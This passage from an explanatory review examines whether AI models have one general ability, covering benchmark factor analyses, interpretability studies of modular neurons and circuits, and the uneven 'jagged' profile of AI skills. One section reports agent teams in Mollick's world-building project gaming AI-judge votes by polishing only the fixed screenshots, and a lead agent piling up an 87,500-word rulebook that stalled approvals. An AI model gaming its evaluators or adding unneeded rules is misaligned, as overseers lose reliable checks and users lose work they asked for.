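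Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that each model has only one capability, and they say that this is not literally true. The index therefore can't prove that models have a single general ability. The assumption could have failed badly, but for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The errors had a pattern. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

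### Correlations that come from progress

Among children aged six to sixteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Studies that pool AI models from several years have the same problem, because newer models tend to score higher on many benchmarks.

Suppose four models come out in one year. Their scores for coding and translation are (30, 30), (30, 40), (40, 30) and (40, 40). A model's coding score tells us nothing about its translation score, so the correlation is 0. The next year, four new models each score 40 points higher on both skills: (70, 70), (70, 80), (80, 70) and (80, 80). The correlation among these four is also 0. A researcher who pools all eight models would calculate the correlation as follows:

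1. The average score for each skill is 55. The models are therefore 25 or 15 points below average in the first year, and 15 or 25 points above it in the second.
2. For each model, multiply its two distances from the average. In the first year this gives 625, 375, 375 and 225, and the second year gives the same numbers. The average, called the covariance, is 400.
3. The variance of each skill is the average squared distance. Half of the squares are 625 and half are 225, so the variance is 425.
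4. The correlation is 400 / 425 = 0.94.

The first principal component explains 97% of the variance in scores pooled across both years, compared with 50% within either year. The models improved at both skills, but we can't infer from the high correlation whether a single improvement caused both gains.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from about 75% to 60%, but this estimate is very uncertain, because the sample is also compatible with a small rise or a fall of more than 30 points. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

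A general factor remains after these adjustments, but it may not be a single ability. Models from the same month can differ greatly in size and budget, and a larger budget may improve every skill at once. If newer models are better because one general ability has improved, removing the trend over time also removes part of what researchers want to measure.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

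Krakauer compared models from different periods on four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
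| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that AI companies took much the same approach until early 2024, building ever larger models and training them on more text, so all skills improved together. Companies then began to specialise, and the general factor weakened.

The 64% comes from only four models, which is too few to show a trend. Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with four models and four benchmarks, and he calls the result descriptive. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from April to September 2024, which removed any real link between the benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance results are usually larger with fewer models. The figure for the last period therefore cannot show that the general factor weakened, or even that those four models had one.

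The tests may also have been too easy by then. Krakauer points out that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once they all score near the maximum. Small errors then determine the ranking, and correlations fall even if the abilities are still related. Spearman gave a similar reason for the weak correlations among students at Columbia.

Krakauer has better evidence for an earlier fall. With graduate-level science questions as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the period to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. Each period had seven models, and both figures are well above chance. He argues that this fall reflects real specialisation, because little progress happens within such short periods. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so progress over time would have raised the 92% more than the 77%.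 He also did not test whether the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Even if the fall is real, reasoning models did not cause it, because they came later.

After he removed the general factor, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and he concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, removing a general factor almost guarantees negative correlations. If a teacher measures each pupil's marks against that pupil's own average, anyone who is above it in some subjects must be below it in others. With five subjects that count equally and vary by similar amounts, the correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the pupils are like.

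Two pairs of subjects were exceptions. Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which could mean that two narrower abilities exist beneath the general factor. But these patterns are unstable. The correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the period ending March 2024 to 0.13 in the next period.

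### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce a dominant general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes different work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work at once.

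Smartphones show how the contingent world would work. Their cameras, screens and processors have all improved over the past fifteen years, so a factor analysis of phones from that period would find a strong "general phone quality" factor. But a better camera doesn't make the processor faster. Manufacturers improve all the parts because buyers want all of them. Money improves the separate parts together, as good nutrition would improve separate abilities together in people whose minds were entirely modular.

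A researcher can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether developers have improved one general ability or many separate ones, because in either case a new or expensive model would beat an old or cheap one at nearly everything.

Epoch gives an example from the history of AI for each world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because they beat specialised programs at many language tasks despite being trained only to predict the next word of text from the web.

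Epoch found some evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis. Models that score high on this component are good at long computer tasks but weaker at mathematics and at understanding images. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

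This component was only borderline significant, so Epoch treats it as weak evidence, but the pattern has persisted. Epoch also publishes indexes for particular subjects. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general index would suggest, and worse at mathematics. But in the two most recent models it covered, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within a point of the general one.

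Epoch considers developers' spending on specialised training material to be stronger evidence against a single general ability. Companies pay for large numbers of practice tasks from particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improving one ability improved all the others. But a company might buy this material even if it expected the benefits to spread to other abilities.

A better test would use a benchmark that measures something developers have not trained their models to do. In the deep world, models with a high general index should still do well on it, while in the contingent world the index should predict little. Epoch cautions that outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model. It adds that benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention, which could make the contingent world look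 more likely than it is.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use with patients. The tests involve completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across the ten models, combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on eleven standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the models had one general ability. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09.

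Neither number is enough to answer the question. With ten models, the true correlation could be almost 0.7 even though the measured one is 0.09. The tests are also not very unusual, because psychologists have used them for decades and the training data probably included descriptions of them. The most direct evidence would come from training a model on one skill and measuring whether its other skills improve.

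The real world could also lie between the two, with training on one skill improving related skills a lot and distant ones a little. Where AI falls in this range affects how progress is likely to continue. Epoch expects broad improvement in the contingent world as well, but only as long as developers can keep paying for it, because progress on one skill would do little to improve the others.

### People and models on the same scale

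Studies of AI models alone can find only differences between models. If every model did 30 points worse on picture puzzles, all the correlations would stay the same, because subtracting the same number from every model's score does not change a correlation. Factor analysis therefore cannot detect a weakness that all models share unless the data also include test-takers other than AI models.

In September 2026, researchers added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to Epoch's index. A single scale could not fit both people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. The two tests therefore rank most people and those models in opposite orders, which a single score for each test-taker cannot reproduce.

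The researchers replaced the single number with four, and named each scale after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | AI compared with people, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every human group |
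| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks that a model carries out by itself, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Early tests of general knowledge and common sense | Unclear, because nobody had tested the newest models |

The models' lead in science reflects their breadth of knowledge more than their research ability. On one chemistry test, the best model answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 43% for people with doctorates in chemistry. The test rewards knowledge of the whole field, whereas research usually requires going further into a small part of it.

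If models keep improving at their recent rate, the researchers expect the best of them to match experts on the puzzles by spring 2027 and to pass the top human performers by mid-2028.

The four scales predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. This is good evidence that one dimension is not enough to describe people and models together, but the evidence for exactly four is weaker. Only 6% of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, many different sets of scales fit equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers.

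The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first was that more expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every scale, so an expert in some field is never worse at abstract puzzles than a skilled generalist. The second was that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before. With only the first assumption, different runs still produced different scales. When the second was added, the runs produced the same four scales, although a version with three scales still gave two different answers.

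The first assumption also builds a form of general ability into the human data, because it rules out experts who know a great deal about their own field but are worse than other people at puzzles. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models of September 2026 were still below the average adult on abstract puzzles, and the forecast dates shifted by months or years.

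## Do AI systems learn separate skills or shared ones?

Benchmark scores show how well an AI model does a task but not how it does it. To find out how, researchers can look inside a language model, switch off chosen parts and test it again. They need this evidence because language models did not evolve, and most arguments that human minds consist of specialised parts are about evolution.

### What shapes a brain and what shapes a network

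A language model is a network of artificial neurons, simple units that each turn many numbers into one. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how strongly the neurons affect one another. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its prediction. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding good answers.

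| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Surviving and leaving offspring | Predicting the next token, and later earning rewards |
| Source of the problems | Situations that recurred over many generations, then one lifetime of experience | Tens of trillions of tokens of text, then practice tasks |
| What changes | Genes, slowly, and connections between brain cells during life | All the parameters, many times during training |
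| Cost of activity | The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy | Training does not penalise the use of more neurons |

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) estimates that an above-average reader would need 5,000 to 50,000 years to read that much text. This weakens the argument from recurring problems. A language model has a single signal of failure, its prediction error, which Cosmides and Tooby thought a purely general learner would lack. A model can also learn Hamilton's rule from a biology textbook, although they pointed out that nobody could discover it in one lifetime.

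Carruthers's arguments about evolution also don't apply to language models, because a model has no animal ancestors and training adjusts all its parameters together instead of changing one part at a time. His argument from computational tractability does apply to networks, but it doesn't establish that they have modules, just as it didn't for people.

Networks could still develop modules for other reasons. Salatiello describes some simulations of evolution in which modules appeared when connections were penalized, and others in which they appeared when the environment kept changing but its sub-problems stayed the same. Ordinary training doesn't penalize connections, but it resembles the second case because a model learns many tasks that have parts in common.

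*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) suggests a further reason why skills might use separate neurons. If two skills use the same neurons, an adjustment that improves one may damage the other. The skills may also interfere with each other when a text requires both, as a detective novel requires reasoning about motives and about the paths of bullets. This argument resembles Carruthers's premise that the parts of a complex system must be able to change separately, but researchers can test it directly in a network.

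### Units for language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and looked for units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. They called the top 1% the model's language units, which is about 1,300 in a model with 131,072 units.

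They then switched off these units in ten models. One model, which had previously continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", now produced "of An O of An O of". Switching off the same number of random units had little effect. Even switching off just the top 0.125% of language units clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding.

The same approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy, and for units that responded to stories about false beliefs. Removing the arithmetic units did the expected damage in only three of ten models, and removing the false-belief units did so in four. All the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might have more specialised units.

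People with aphasia can often still reason, but a model without its language units can't understand any question, because it receives its problems as text.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the units AlKhamissi and colleagues switched off are language units. Some neurons in a language model have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a search for large differences in activity will tend to find these outliers. Even rounding their values slightly can ruin a model's performance, and AlKhamissi and colleagues set the units they found to zero. The damage may therefore show only that the method found outliers. Random units are a poor control because they rarely include any outliers.

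Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model that can do a task almost unaided, even when the rest of the model receives activity from a different problem. They found circuits for ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as making the plural of an invented word. The others tested knowledge and reasoning, such as remembering which box contains an apple.

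Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of connections in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180 = 0.11. The median overlap across all pairs of tasks was also 0.11. Overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks and 0.11 between a language task and a reasoning task, so there was no sign of a single language region.

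The division between language and reasoning was clearer when Hanna and colleagues tested how well the circuit for one task could do another. Language circuits did better on other language tasks than on reasoning tasks, and reasoning circuits did better on other reasoning tasks. All the circuits shared a "backbone" of connections that ran through the whole depth of the model. Leaving this backbone out of the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10.

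### Different neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues found a much stronger division in larger models. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the model's answer was to that neuron.

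Across every pair of tasks, the top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differed from task to task. But 3.0% is still far more than the overlap of about 0.05% expected between two random sets of this size.

Next they set the top neurons for one task to the values those neurons would have had in the other version of the problem, and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. This avoids the main objection to setting neurons to zero, because the new values are ones the neurons normally take.

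| Neurons changed | Loss of accuracy on tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might specialise in words about people or objects rather than in kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an old model that can represent the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, they found only the division between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer divisions come with the ability to reason, though GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

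Han and colleagues conclude that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, because brains and language models developed it separately. But the two cases are not fully independent. Language models learn from text written by people, who already treat arithmetic, objects and other people's feelings as separate subjects, so the models may have picked up these divisions from the text.

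### Arithmetic as a collection of small rules

The mechanisms within one of these domains can be narrower still. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. They found a circuit that accounts for 96% of one model's performance on these problems. In each layer that produces the answer, the circuit needs only about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total.

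Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron makes answers ending in 8 more likely, and a third does the same for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third picks out 158, so together they give the right answer without any one of them doing the subtraction.

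Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. A model can often do without one rule because other rules still favour the right answer.

The rules also developed gradually, rather than suddenly replacing an earlier method. In a model whose developers saved copies of it during training, the rules were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule themselves. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, and they acknowledge that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

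A narrow rule can still be useful in many places. Anthropic's researchers describe an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku on their Transformer Circuits Thread site. They found a feature, a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The model uses it in contexts as different as journals, astronomical data and tax. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, one of the model's answers changed from 1995 to 1998.

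The model can also use such a result as an intermediate step. Its "4 + 5" features would normally lead it to answer 9, but in (4 + 5) × 3, the rest of the expression makes it use the 9 to reach 27. The rule is specialised, but the model can use it in any task that needs it.

### Features shared between languages

Languages are a good test of whether skills are shared, because the same question can be asked in each. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. The model then produced the word for "large" in the language of the question. Larger models shared more features across languages.

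*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma shares about 90% of its features between languages, and that sharing in Alibaba's Qwen increases with depth. But the most consistently shared features mainly mark the structure of an answer, such as the end of a sentence or the move from reasoning to the result. A high percentage of shared features therefore does not show that a model reasons the same way in every language.

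Switching off parts of a model gives more direct evidence. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing a core set of parameters damaged every language, while removing those that mattered most for one language did smaller, more selective damage. Sharing also appears on a smaller scale, within grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues examined 67 features of English grammar in seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, and found that different kinds of agreement, such as that between subject and verb in "the keys are", rely on the same units.

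### Why "experts" need not be experts

Many recent language models use a design called mixture of experts, which sounds like a mind made of modules. Some layers of these models have several parallel blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. Suppose a layer has eight experts, and the router picks two and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The layer's output is 0.7 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The layer can store what eight experts have learned but does only a quarter of the computation needed to run all eight.

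Developers adopted the design mainly for this efficiency. Salatiello reports that an early version increased a model's capacity 1,000-fold with only a modest rise in computation.

The router and the experts learn together, dividing the work in whatever way improves the model's predictions, so designers don't have to assign mathematics to one expert and history to another. The router chooses experts token by token, so neighbouring words in a sentence can go to different experts. Salatiello's review found that modules specialise in sub-tasks when designers know how a problem divides and assign the modules accordingly. When the structure of the problem is unknown, modules often do not specialise, and they do not consistently improve performance.

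Developers can deliberately train experts to specialise. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that trained experts to divide their work in a brain-like way. The models reasoned as well as before, and researchers found them easier to interpret and steer. The six models that Han and colleagues studied have no built-in experts, yet they used largely separate neurons for different domains. A network's design therefore does not reliably show whether it has modules in the psychologist's sense.

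### Does learning one thing help with another?

A model can use separate neurons for two skills even if learning one helped it to learn the other, so researchers have to vary what a model learns to measure transfer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with small models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The researchers also trained a model on the other four languages alone.

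They gave each feature a score from 0, if it was active in only one language, to 1, if it was equally active in all five. A feature equally active in two languages and inactive in the others would score 0.43. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern was the same whatever share of the training data was in English, even when there was none.

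A model's middle layers seem to hold meanings that languages have in common, while its outer layers handle the words of each language. This counts against the idea that models translate everything into English and think in it. Changing a small set of features near the end of the network could make a model answer in a different language. The shared meanings did not appear in four-layer models, so they may require a network of a certain size.

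Transfer would also explain why the model trained on 90% English did reasonably well in Arabic, which made up only 2.5% of its text. Measuring the benefit exactly would require comparing this model with one trained on the same Arabic text alone. Arabic still lagged, partly because the models received its words in small fragments, which the first few layers had to put back together. Further training strengthened the weak connections. A model can therefore share knowledge between languages and still be much worse in one of them.

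Languages are an easy case for transfer because they express much the same ideas in different words. Mathematics and medicine have less in common, so transfer between languages is weak evidence of transfer between subjects. Salatiello's review gives mixed evidence on tasks in general. Developers can often adapt a trained model to a new task by training only its last layers or small added modules, so much of what it has learned must be reusable. But Salatiello also reports that learning one task gives current systems limited help with another, and that they often lose old skills when they learn new ones. In one experiment, networks developed separate parts for separate rules but did not reuse them when the rules appeared in new combinations.

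*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, offers a simple way to think about these differences. Each skill has a direction of parameter change that improves it fastest. Imagine a network with two parameters, where coding improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and mathematics in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The inner product of the two directions is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so a small step in the coding direction improves mathematics 60% as much as coding, if both skills are equally sensitive to parameter changes. If a third skill improves fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), the same step makes it worse. On this view, transfer is a matter of degree that differs between pairs of skills and can change during training.

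### What the methods can miss

Together, the experiments suggest that language models reuse many narrow mechanisms across tasks, use partly separate groups of neurons for broad kinds of reasoning, and represent meanings in a form shared by several languages. This fits neither Epoch's "deep" world, where one ability underlies everything, nor the purely "contingent" one, where each skill needs its own training.

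However, comparing nearly identical problems can miss general-purpose mechanisms. If a model had a mechanism for keeping track of its goal, that mechanism might be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so Han and colleagues' method would give it a score of zero, however important it was. Their results are strong evidence that models handle the content of different domains separately, but weaker evidence that models lack a shared ability to reason. The backbone that Hanna and colleagues found might be part of such an ability, but researchers disagree about what its neurons do.

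Results also depend on how researchers measure a unit's importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for Chinese and English units in 17 models. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of the 17, the English units were not reliably specific to English. Under another importance measure, the difference between the two languages reversed.

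Features have a similar problem, because researchers find them by training a second network to describe a model's activity as a combination of patterns, and they choose how many patterns it may use. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared sets of 512 to 131,072 features and found that many features from small sets reappeared in all the larger ones. Many researchers had expected larger sets to split them into different features. The result makes features more credible as real parts of a model, though the test covered only two models, both of a kind that represents texts as lists of numbers. Features may still leave a lot out. Anthropic's researchers often had to push them far beyond their normal levels to change Claude's behaviour, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

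Most of these experiments also examine how a model chooses a single word or number, but current AI systems can work on one problem for hours, writing out steps and checking results. Such a system can combine narrow skills, choosing the order as it goes, to solve problems that it couldn't solve with any one of them. If AI systems have a general ability of this kind, it may lie in how they choose the next step, which researchers cannot see by studying one step at a time.

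## Why are AI abilities so uneven?

People are often surprised by which tasks an AI system does well and which it does badly. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues measured this unevenness in a 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, the consultants who had it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. The researchers also chose a task that looked about as hard but that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

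Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because it did not match people's sense of which tasks are hard. Gans (2026) notes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later wrote of "jagged intelligence".

### Uneven compared with what?

Both parts of the definition of jaggedness depend on people. An ability profile is "very uneven" compared with human performance, and a failure is close to expert performance on another task only if people consider the two tasks similar.

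In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell writes that in people, but not in AI, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that models rank in much the same order on different benchmarks, because all the models may still fail at something a child can do.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Suppose an average adult and an AI system take three tests, each scored out of 100.

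| Test | Adult | AI system | AI's score relative to the adult's | Adult's score relative to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 10 | 100 | 10 times | one tenth |
| Reading | 80 | 80 | equal | equal |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 100 | 10 | one tenth | 10 times |

The AI system's abilities are very uneven when measured against the adult's, and the adult's are just as uneven when measured against the AI system's. People rarely notice how uneven their own abilities are, because nearly everyone they know has the same strengths and weaknesses.

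In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals' senses and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over a tiny part of that time. How hard a task feels to people therefore depends on how well evolution prepared them for it, and is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

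Language models have changed this pattern but not removed it. AI systems can now converse fluently, which people find effortless, because developers had a vast supply of writing to train them on. Developers have much less data about handling objects.

Researchers can try to avoid using humans as the yardstick by measuring what each task demands. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump. If an athlete has cleared 85% of their jumps, we can't predict the next one without knowing how high the bars were. They had two AI models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of 19,535 test questions demanded of abilities such as memory and planning. They then worked out each tested system's level on eight groups of abilities from the questions it got right.

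The scores of the six AI systems that Prunty and colleagues tested varied more between abilities than between model families. This suggests that much of the unevenness comes from something the developers have in common, such as similar data and training methods. But they caution that a 4 for one ability is not equivalent to a 4 for another, so the size of the differences between abilities depends partly on how they wrote the scales. They also based the levels partly on how many people could meet them, so the scores still involve a comparison with humans.

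### The profile in late 2026

In April 2025, Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 might be "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people needed expertise to know where to trust them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) applies the same label to Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, but now finds that the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

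Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. From a single request, it turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, although he could find no public instructions for doing so. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, but the first version was dull and the second was childish. The model fixed each problem in minutes once he pointed it out, but it found none of them on its own.

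凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes Mollick's largest project, in which Fable 5.2 directed teams of AI agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. The quality varied, and three teams had separately built a whirlwind of animals, so Mollick told the system to stop building and polish what it had.

While polishing the worlds, the agents required each new version to beat the old one in a vote by AI judges on 12 fixed screenshots. The teams soon learned to improve only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, then kept adding a rule for each new problem and never deleted one. After twelve days the rulebook had 87,500 words, and getting one world approved took about a day. None of the agents asked whether the rules still served their purpose. Production recovered only after Mollick had another team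 of agents review the process as outside consultants.

Mollick points out that good human organisations do this too, and that his instruction was vague. A fault that people share is not an example of jaggedness as defined above. The contrast between the model's technical skill and its lack of judgement is a better example, because a person who could direct dozens of programming teams would usually know when to stop.

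Test scores also show fast but uneven progress. The third edition of Chollet's puzzle test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so its shortfall of almost 30 points on the standard setup came from the way the model was connected to the games.

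The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models in its comparison. The same model can therefore match professionals on many projects but fall short on more than half.

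Simpler failures also persist. August (2026) tested the best models on jigsaw puzzles for a few hours over several days and found them "shockingly bad" as of July 2026, comparing them to Olympic athletes who can't tie their own shoes.

### A profile in ten domains

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two models on ten kinds of ability from the standard hierarchical theory of human intelligence. Each is worth 10 points, with full marks for matching a well-educated adult.

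| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Whether GPT-5 is more jagged than GPT-4 depends on the measure. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, so the profile became more uneven in absolute terms. But the average score rose from 2.7 to 5.7, so the standard deviation fell from about 100% of the average to 55%. Each domain's score is capped at 10, so the table doesn't show how far the models exceed any individual in areas such as general knowledge.

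The same problem affects a finding about creativity. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of older models for as many different ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models varied more from question to question, which Mathur and colleagues treat as a sign of jaggedness. But a model can't produce fewer than zero ideas, so the spread will tend to grow as the average rises. The result might have been different if they had measured the spread as a share of the average.

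Models released since GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, have improved greatly at on-the-spot reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle edition that came before the games, o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. In the September 2026 comparison with human groups, the best models probably did better than the average adult on abstract puzzles. Long-term memory has changed less. A model can keep notes and reread them, but it does not normally learn from each day's work as an employee does. This may be partly why Mollick's agents needed their enormous rulebook, since a written rule was the easiest way to pass a lesson to the next agent.

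### A model that fails only at easy puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a small language model whose failures are easy to trace. The model plays the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

Bhatia wrote each game as a string of symbols. The first 16 describe the starting board, the next ones name each tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. He generated a million random boards, had a conventional program solve each one, and trained the model on the million games. The model learned to predict the next symbol, as chatbots learn to predict the next word, so after reading a starting board it predicts the moves one at a time.

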